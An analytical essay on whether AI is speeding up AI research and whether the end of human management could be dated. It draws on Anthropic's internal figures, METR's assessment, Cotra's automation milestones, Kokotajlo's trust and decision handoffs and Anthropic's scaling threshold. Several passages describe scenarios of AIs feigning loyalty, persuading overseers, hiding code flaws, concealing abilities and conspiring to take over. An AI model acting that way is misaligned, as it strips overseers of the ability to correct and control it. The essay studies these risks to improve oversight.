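An acceleration can sustain itself without full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback already is, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to this score. If r is about 1, as they assume, the process will fade unless a 4.5-point gain doubles the amount of research done, which is about 15% more research for each point.

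Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from engineers' reports of how much faster they work with AI, that each point has added about 9% to research effort since companies introduced coding agents. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by only about half. The feedback is therefore too weak so far to sustain itself, but it has been getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and engineers' reports of their own productivity are a poor measure of research output.

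The conclusion also depends heavily on r. If r were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 8%, slightly below the present figure, and the evidence would suggest that a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. If r were 0.63, as it might be with a shortage of experiments, the threshold would rise to about 24%.

### An experiment that would narrow the range

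More historical data of the same kind would not settle the value of r, because researchers, chips and training data all grew together. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary both labour and computing between teams. This would be expensive with people, but a company could use AI agents instead. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

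The most useful version would keep the chips fixed and have AI agents improve the same training software through several doublings of efficiency. The company would record how much AI labour each doubling took. In the minimal model, each doubling takes about 1.6 times as much labour as the last if r is 1.5, and about 2.7 times as much if r is 0.7. The dividing line is a factor of 2, and an experiment with many teams could probably show which side of it the result falls on. Giving some teams more computing power than others would show whether labour can replace experiments, and retraining larger models with the winning methods would show whether the gains carry over to them.

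Companies could report how fast AI is becoming more efficient without running any experiments. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the model's other inputs combined. When the simulations are ranked by how fast efficiency improves, an explosion occurs in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth.

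Even a precise result would describe only the range of software the teams had tested, and Ord stresses that no measurement over a limited range can prove how the process will continue. The agents might also use up easy improvements that exist only in small models. Checking this requires enough computing power for a leading company's largest training runs, so very few organisations could run the whole experiment.

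## What measurements inside AI companies show so far

Without such an experiment, the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from AI companies' records of who does the work and how fast new models improve. Most of the published figures are about Anthropic, which also produced many of them.

### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code's release in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have cited a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that that increase almost certainly overstates the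 gain in productivity, because counting lines of code ignores their quality.

In September, Anthropic reported a figure that bears more directly on human management, the share of its research work that AI did with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The rise doesn't prove that the amount of closely supervised work fell. If the number of closely supervised projects had stayed at 99 while the number of loosely supervised ones grew from 1 to 35, the share would have risen by the same amount.

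It is harder to establish how much faster all this makes research. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold gain would make AI as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings, and calls this very unlikely. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also questioned the company's staff survey, objecting to the sample size and the framing of the questions and noting that people find such gains hard to estimate accurately.

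Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the code instead. Kwa calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is doubtful for the earlier part of the period, because many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and matched it only in 2026.

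### Choosing what to try next

Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the code was originally, so the comparison between models is more informative than the figure of 52.

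Anthropic also tested research judgement. It found 129 moments in real work sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher took a detour that set the work back. It showed Claude only what had happened before the detour and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

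Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had chosen badly, so the test isn't a fair comparison of models and researchers. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At those two rates, Mythos Preview would beat researchers overall only if more than about two-thirds of their decisions left room for improvement. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models faced the same cases.

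Claude can also plan its own experiments once it is given a problem. In an AI safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring rubric. Models did badly when they had to think of something worth building. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI may therefore be good at planning the work on a problem but still poor at finding one worth solving.

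### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try those models itself.

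Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The team said it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

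The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how task difficulty varies, and those can matter more. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and preferred to read it as a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a milder acceleration.

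| Data and method | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers, METR | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's models, with a separate jump at Mythos, dprkay | 1.63 times after the jump |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a one-time jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but that the newer internal models make this hard to believe.

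### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration in progress. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

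The blogger nostalgebraist, discussing METR's finding in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length by trial and error. Nobody credited that change to AI doing research, since the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor in late 2025, and the reason may be that it adopted the same training method on a large scale a year later.

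This fits METR's view that AI wasn't the main cause at first. The dispute is over why progress has stayed fast. A one-off change in method could also explain that, because OpenAI's pace remained high after 2024. The passages Anthropic removed include METR's reasons for preferring AI as the explanation.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on missing evidence, but readers have to trust its judgement. The full evidence might not settle the matter either, because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them.

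The study also showed how much a company's public statements can leave out. Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

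### Task lengths and prediction errors

Two other trends provide a check on the benchmark scores. One is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. METR originally found that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. By early 2026 the doubling time had fallen to about 3.5 months, or growth of roughly tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's updated figures. Anthropic's June article gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

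The faster trend began in 2024, before AI could do much research, so help from AI can't have started it. Readers of the post noticed that the speed-up looked weaker for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time than for those it completes half the time. Some METR staff suspected that the estimates for recent models were noisy. The author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a large share of computing power.

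That slowdown had not clearly arrived by November 2026. METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, although models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at programming. *METR Time Horizons* had guessed that AI would double the speed of companies' research once models could do six-month tasks, perhaps in early 2028. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI had nearly doubled the speed of research there more than a year before that date.

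The other trend is pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability its models assign to each correct piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year on average and now rises by about 17%.

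This striking change doesn't mean that AI research has become seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI was catching up. The company had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI fixed the problems, it could apply all its stored-up ideas and use computing power it had been unable to use well. On this account, ordinary human research produced most of the sudden improvement. Gains from catching up should run out, so a continued rapid fall through 2027 would count against gw's explanation.

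Loss also leaves out part of what makes a model capable. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models practise tasks such as programming. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

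Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has broken sharply from its earlier trend, while broad capability indices have not. On 5 December, METR tentatively attributed this gap to differences in how much models benefit from writing longer answers. A model that predicts text much better might therefore gain less than expected on tests that reward long reasoning.

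### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study and saw only the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) she argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger boost to the researchers themselves. The argument has three steps:

1. **Software must speed up by more than overall progress.** Progress comes from both better software and more training compute, and compute isn't growing any faster than before. If each used to contribute half, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software used to contribute two-thirds, the figure is 2.5. Cotra allows for uncertainty about AI's role and uses two to three.
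2. **Labour must speed up by more than software.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, which gives four to nine times.
3. **The boost has to keep growing.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the boost needed is larger still, perhaps ten times.

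A tenfold boost here means that every researcher does everything ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain but notes that it is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls on the company's Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats those polls as very loose evidence.

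The result depends heavily on its assumptions. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, the first two steps give a boost of only about 3. If computing makes up two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, labour must rise by the cube of the software speed-up, not the square, and the boost becomes 8 to 27.

Cotra then considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded, and says that the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

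How sharply AI progress accelerates depends on how much each gain in ability adds to the pace. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and each additional year's worth of progress, measured at the old rate, doubles the pace again. The first year's worth takes six months, the second three months, and the third six weeks, and any number of them would fit into twelve months. If each one raises the pace by only a tenth, the next twelve months bring little more than two years' worth.

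So far, the public record shows one change in Anthropic's pace of improvement rather than continual acceleration. The public scores since late 2025 form roughly a straight line, according to nostalgebraist. If the pace had doubled each time Anthropic made what used to be a year's worth of progress, the company would have ended the past year improving about four times as fast as when it began, and its scores would curve upwards. This is a rough test, and the data are too sparse to rule out a curve. The scores of internal models may also show one.

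Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the arrival of full automation and what follows it as separate matters. He takes METR's finding as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. He divides the feedback into three links:

- **Better AI adds research labour.** This link now looks much stronger to him, because two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced a great deal of extra labour.
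- **Labour adds to total research effort.** Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour is almost useless without extra chips. But a shortage of experiments could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace.
- **Research effort produces better AI.** He has become slightly more optimistic about this link, since part of the recent progress seems to have come more easily than expected.

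Davidson concludes that "it could still go either way". METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, which favours Cotra's extrapolation. But METR wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Forecasts have also been too low. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

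### Which layers of management are shrinking

The figures show most clearly that people are doing less of the work themselves. The growing volume of code also puts pressure on human review. With eight times as much code per engineer and the same hours of review, each line would get an eighth of the attention it once did. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

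AI also makes some of these measurements. Claude judged which next step was better in the test of research judgement, and it also decides whether a coding session succeeded. By this second measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. A bias shared by the model doing the work and the model judging it could raise both scores without anyone noticing.

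AI has begun to take over the lower-level choices about what to work on, such as the next experiment or the next step of an investigation. People still decide which problems deserve attention, and Anthropic reports having more new ideas and initiatives than it can pursue. The commentator Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from its data that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year. His projection assumes that AI will learn to find worthwhile problems as quickly as it learned to work on them. METR's test of evaluation design doesn't yet support that assumption.

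None of these figures measures how far people still set goals, approve decisions or stop systems. A company could double its rate of progress whether its staff examined every training run or approved them all unread. To tell the difference, it would have to record how often people reject what AI proposes, how long they spend on each approval, and whether they catch deliberately planted faults. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only one person's remark, but someone in that position could approve a release without being able to judge it, and the share of AI-written code wouldn't show that.

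## Whether the end of human management could be dated

A manager can keep approving an AI's work long after losing the ability to judge it, and the company's output may not show when that happened. Researchers have proposed more precise markers for the end of human management, and companies and lawmakers have written others into rules, but these markers don't all give the same kind of date.

Some events can be dated because people can measure them as they happen. The first reactor started on 2 December 1942, when Fermi's team watched its instruments as the neutron level kept climbing. Other events happen on a particular day that nobody recognizes at the time. The last dodo died on some day in the seventeenth century, but nobody knew then that it was the last. Some dates exist only because people agreed on them. Growing up takes years, but in many countries the law makes a person an adult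 on their eighteenth birthday.

### A laboratory without its people

In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures how much a field depends on people by asking how far its output would fall if they all left. In every major sector of the economy the answer has always been 100%. Farmers have far more machinery than they had in the year 1000, but if nobody could do any farm work, the tractors would stand still and everyone would starve. Cotra describes three milestones on the way from there to a field that no longer needs people:

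- **Adequacy:** AIs can just about produce something by themselves, so losing the people would cost less than 100% of output.
- **Parity:** losing the AIs would cost more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would raise output.

Cotra's definition of "full automation" of AI research falls between parity and supremacy. It requires that the leading AI company's technical progress would slow by less than 25% if the company fired its whole technical staff. She calls that number "pretty arbitrary".

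Suppose a laboratory's people and AIs together produce 100 units of research a month. The table shows what the AIs could produce alone at each stage.

| Stage | Output of the AIs alone | Effect of removing the people |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | Output falls by 100% |
| Adequacy | 5 | Output falls by 95% |
| Parity | 30 | Output falls by 70% |
| "Full automation" | 80 | Output falls by 20% |
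| Supremacy | 105 | Output rises by 5% |

At the parity stage in this example, the people alone would produce 20, so losing the AIs would cut output by 80%, while losing the people would cut it by 70%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because each group makes the other more productive. Parity resembles Bostrom's crossover, the point at which an AI system drives most of its own improvement, but it is far from the end of human work, since the laboratory would still lose more than two-thirds of its output without its people.

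Each milestone has a date, the first day on which the AIs could keep going alone, but the company could observe it only by sending its human staff away. At adequacy, it would lose 95% of its research to learn that the AIs can manage the other 5%, so Cotra expects adequacy to pass unnoticed. She thinks that present agents, left alone, would probably get stuck within weeks, halting progress. But she isn't certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance AI a little over several years.

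A short experiment could also mislead. If the staff left, the agents would still have existing plans, half-finished experiments and training runs under way. They could report new results for weeks without having a useful idea of their own. A company could run a cheaper and longer test by giving some agents 1% of its chips and no human help for six months. Progress on new problems would be good evidence of adequacy, but the agents might fail because they had too few chips.

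Supremacy is hard to detect at first because the gain from removing people is small. Suppose the output of otherwise similar research teams has a standard deviation of 20 units. To show clearly that removing people raises average output from 100 to 105, a company would need about 128 teams with people and 128 without. Most companies would notice only after the gap had grown much larger.

The date of parity also depends on what counts as output, and the same company could be far from parity by one measure and close to it by another. Output could mean the speed at which models improve. If METR's guesses about Anthropic are right, losing AI would cut the pace there from 1.9 times the old rate to 1.2 times, a loss of 37%, so parity would come only when AIs alone could keep up 63% of the present pace. Output could also mean the amount of research work that gets done. If AI multiplies that tenfold,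 as Cotra tentatively estimates, losing the AIs would remove 90% of it, and parity would come as soon as AIs alone could do slightly more than 10% of the present work.

Cotra's forecasts for AI research are in round numbers. She expected adequacy within a couple of years and said she wouldn't be totally shocked if it had already happened. Parity could follow a couple of years after that. A company at parity would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, so she expected supremacy within another year. Her extrapolation from METR's findings in November would shorten this schedule considerably.

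### The example of chess

Cotra gives chess as an example of a field where AI has reached supremacy. Anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible for their money would now use a computer alone. A person working with a computer can still draw against another computer, but only by accepting every move their own computer suggests.

Chess should be the easiest field in which to date the end of human usefulness, since games are short and cheap to run and their results are clear, but no match marks the date. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, but Kasparov was playing without a computer's help. For years afterwards, people working with computers could still outplay computers alone. In 2005, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament that admitted any combination of people and machines. At some later point, human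 partners stopped improving the computers' play.

Finding the day when human partners stopped helping computers play would have taken extraordinary effort. Suppose that a human partner lowered a computer's score against an identical computer from 50% to 49%. If no games were drawn, it would take about 10,000 games to distinguish that drop from chance, and the partner would have to take part in all of them. The programs would have improved before the test was finished. AI research is much harder to test, because a project can take months, nobody can replay it under the same conditions, and researchers don't agree on how to score it.

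### Chips, factories and power plants

Cotra applies the same three milestones to AI production, which makes six in all. Production covers everything needed to make and run AI, including chips, chip factories and the machines inside them, and power plants. She expects automated research to produce AIs that learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and controlling robots, from far less data than present systems need. After that, progress would depend mainly on building enough robots and using AI in enough places.

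AIs could reach adequacy at a more definite point in production than in research. Suppose that making chips takes 50 essential steps and AIs can do 49 of them. Without people, output still falls to zero once the spare parts run out. When AIs master the last step, production can continue without people. Steady progress would therefore lead to a fairly definite date. People could see it coming by counting the remaining steps, and a factory running without staff would be easy to observe.

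Supremacy in production would be the most visible of the six milestones, but it would come too late to be a useful warning. Cotra thinks that human involvement would then worsen the result of any physical task whose success an outsider could check, such as mining ore or launching something into space. By then, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AIs could easily take over if they wanted to.

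### Trust and decisions

Cotra's milestones concern who does the work. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), a draft posted for comment, Kokotajlo asks who is in control and distinguishes two kinds of handoff that people often confuse. In a trust handoff, people put AIs in a position where the AIs could choose to harm them seriously. In a decision handoff, AIs make the decisions in practice, even if a person still signs off on them.

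Trust handoffs and decision handoffs can both happen on a small scale. A programmer who lets Claude write most of a program has handed over trust if Claude could hide a security flaw in it that the programmer would miss. If the programmer also stops thinking about how to organise the files and accepts every suggestion that isn't obviously unreasonable, the programmer has handed over those decisions too. On the largest scale, a trust handoff means that some group of AIs could plausibly take over the world if it tried, and a decision handoff means that AIs are steering society.

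Kokotajlo compares decision handoff to a child king trusting a grand vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, and the vizier would obey if the king objected. But anyone predicting whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier and mostly ignore the king.

The two handoffs can happen far apart in time. In the version of the *AI 2027* scenario that ends with AIs taking over, the trust handoff comes around September 2027, when thousands of copies of one AI are designing their own successor and helping to run the network security meant to contain them. For at least several months afterwards, chief executives and politicians still argue about what to do and issue orders, which the AIs obey because they are pretending to be loyal. The gap is longer in the scenario's other ending. By July 2028 an AI has negotiated a complex treaty with its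 Chinese counterpart, and the human committee in charge no longer objects to anything, because the AI patiently persuaded it that each of its past objections was wrong.

People might also have good reasons to keep making the decisions after handing over trust. An honest, obedient AI could still have different long-term aims or be more willing to take risks, just as a trustworthy chief executive might take a charity in a direction its board did not want. The opposite order is also possible in principle, with AIs making all the important decisions while other AIs and human monitors watched them so closely that they could not seize power. Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine.

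He expects powerful people to trust AIs too early but keep making decisions themselves for too long. For a time, AIs would be able to take over, yet people would still slow down useful work by insisting on approving it. To an outsider, human management might look unusually busy during that period.

The date of a trust handoff is hard to observe because it depends on what AIs could do if they tried, rather than on what they have done. If a company gives its AI agents access to its security systems in January, when they are too weak to misuse it, and installs a much better model in June, the trust handoff happens in June, even though nobody changed any permissions that month. Testers can tell a model to attempt sabotage and see whether reviewers catch it, but a model that concealed its abilities would make the handoff seem later than it was.

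A handoff of decisions to AI leaves more evidence. Approval rates reveal little, since managers and the AI may already agree. A company could instead ask managers to write down their own choice before they see the AI's recommendation. If the two differ in 30 cases out of 100 and the final decision follows the AI in 27 of those 30, the AI prevails in 90% of disagreements, and an outsider who wants to understand the company's decisions would do well to study the AI.

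Even this test fails if the AI has already shaped what the manager thinks. A commenter on Kokotajlo's draft suggests the term "epistemic handoff" for this and gives the example of a president who makes every decision personally but relies on an AI's briefings. The two would hardly ever disagree, and anyone reading the record would see a leader with firm opinions of their own.

### Whether a handoff is an event

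Kokotajlo says that both handoffs are matters of degree and that he treats them as events only for convenience. One commenter thinks this causes confusion. In the mildest kind of trust handoff Kokotajlo describes, AIs from different companies monitor one another, and people lose only if all the AIs conspire. But that is very close to the arrangement he recommends for avoiding a trust handoff. Two people could therefore disagree about whether to hand over trust while wanting the same safeguards. Nobody could show that a forecast of the date had been wrong, either.

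The same commenter doubts that anyone will ever make a decision that feels like handing over trust. A company might widen an agent's access to save time, install a better model because customers want it, and drop a check that never finds anything. Each choice would have its own justification, and the handoff might be complete without any meeting having recorded it.

By Kokotajlo's standard, employers have already handed trust to their employees. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and its board spends little time watching them. All workers acting together could take everything that shareholders own. But few people would conclude that shareholders have lost control, because almost everything in society discourages workers from doing this.

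The comparison with employees is a good reason not to equate a trust handoff with the end of human control. It is less reassuring about AI, because employees make their own separate choices. If each of 1,000 employees independently had a 1% chance of joining a plot, the chance of all of them joining would be practically zero. A thousand copies of one model in the same situation might all make the same choice, so the chance of all of them joining could be close to 1%. Employers also have centuries of experience with what employees do when nobody is watching, and there is no comparable record for AI.

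Kokotajlo liked the comparison and said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms. He denied that they were unfalsifiable but agreed it would be nice if they were easier to measure. The commenter would rather track how much oversight people have, how well they have designed the checks, and how far power rests with one AI instead of several competing ones. Outsiders could observe some of this and see which way a company was moving, without anyone having to name the day it crossed a threshold.

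### The point of no return

A date can also matter because of what people can no longer do after it. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, an essay from 2020, argued that planners should care less about the day AIs take over than about the "point of no return", when people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That point could come years before AIs have any political power, and before conventional milestones such as a four-year doubling of world output. He gives three examples:

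- A superhuman AI is still safely contained, but nobody knows how to give it the right aims, and competitors will soon build and release their own. The AIs might need years to conquer the world, but nobody could stop them any more.
- Weak, specialised AIs have spread through the economy. They make so much money that nobody can muster the political support to slow their development or keep them out of powerful positions.
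- AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so partisan that governments and AI companies won't take the danger seriously.

In all three cases, people still hold every office and give every order. In the last two, no AI is anywhere near superintelligence. Someone watching for the end of human management would probably see nothing unusual on the day it happened.

Critics replied that each way of changing course has its own point of no return. Similarly, the last moment to catch a dropped ball depends on the net. A net that can stop a ball moving at up to 20 metres a second works for the first two seconds of the fall, and one that can withstand 30 metres a second works for about three. It might be too late for a ten-year research programme when there is still time for a treaty, and too late for a treaty when governments could still shut down data centres.

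The critics also argued that people lose influence continuously. A pessimist could say that some was lost when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work to make AI safe. Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so the point comes when most of that influence is gone. He had already acknowledged in the essay that influence might fade over several years and might already be fading.

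The definition of "most" matters more when the change is slow. If people's influence shrinks by 20% a year, half of it is gone after about three years and nine-tenths after about ten, so two reasonable definitions give dates seven years apart. If their influence instead falls from 90% of its present level to 5% within a month, both definitions give the same month. The idea of a point of no return therefore suits a sudden break much better than gradual disempowerment.

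Cotra's milestones behave in the same way. Suppose that the output of AIs alone rises steadily from 5 to 105. If full automation is defined as a loss of 10% rather than 25%, the AIs have to reach 90 instead of 75. This delays the date by 18 months if the whole rise takes ten years, and by about nine days if it takes two months. An abrupt end to human management would be easy to date afterwards, but people would have little chance to measure it as it happened.

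### Anthropic's threshold

A company can avoid some of these arguments by choosing a number in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research, which the company can meet in either of two ways:

1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
2. Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall abilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The comparison is both with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

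The first condition resembles Cotra's full automation. The second could be met with everyone still working. "Double the rate" means two years' progress in one. If better software and extra computing power previously multiplied effective compute by 9 in a year, they would now have to multiply it by 81 in the same time. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

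Even a threshold with an exact number didn't produce an exact date. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had not met the threshold, but was less confident of this than before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's position changed that autumn through successive versions of the prospectus for its stock market listing.

| Date in 2026 | Judgement |
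|---|---|
| August | Anthropic: not yet met |
| 2 November | Anthropic: "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR: the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed it already |
| 6 November | Cotra: apparently crossed already |
| 9 November | Anthropic: its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet it, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic: met, judging by the models it expects and its overall rate of progress |

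Zinner points out that the last two judgements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. METR's judgement is also more cautious than it may seem. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. Cotra relied on METR's public report and the wording of the policy, which requires only that AI's role in the doubling be plausible and substantial.

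Part of the difficulty is that the evidence was so close to the threshold of 2. No measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish METR's figure of 1.97 from 2. Brinsa reports that Anthropic privately thought its own estimate, just below 2, was more likely to be too high than too low. The choice of baseline can matter more than these measurement errors. Suppose progress is now 1.9 times as fast as its earlier average, but the fastest sustained stretch before AI helped was 1.2 times as fast as that average. Measured against that stretch, as the policy also requires, progress is only about 1.6 times as fast.

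Measurements also lag behind changes in the pace of progress. If the pace rises steadily to three times its old level over two years, it reaches double the old level after 12 months, but the average over the preceding year doesn't reach double until month 18. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in its prospectus. It wrote in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added in November that this had happened to it before. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

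The policy lets Anthropic rely on what it expects, so the company can declare the threshold met before the evidence is complete. That is sensible if the purpose is to prepare in time, but it makes the date a judgement that outsiders can't check. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing them, and the prospectus doesn't specify which models the company has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

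The commercial setting is another reason for caution. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, and describes the intelligence explosion as one of the promises of the AI boom. A company about to sell shares may benefit from telling investors that its research is accelerating, though it also has to warn them about risks. METR's separate findings make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the acceleration, but they don't explain why it announced the result on 10 November rather than in August or the following spring.

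Companies can also change their own thresholds. In March 2025, Anthropic divided its threshold for AI research into two levels, the lower being the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. The current policy refers instead to replacing the entire research staff, which an AI would achieve much later. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold.

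In this case Anthropic did announce that it had met the threshold, and the policy sets out its planned response. Anthropic intends to keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development work and to have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' aims, and reports that outside experts will review. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone.

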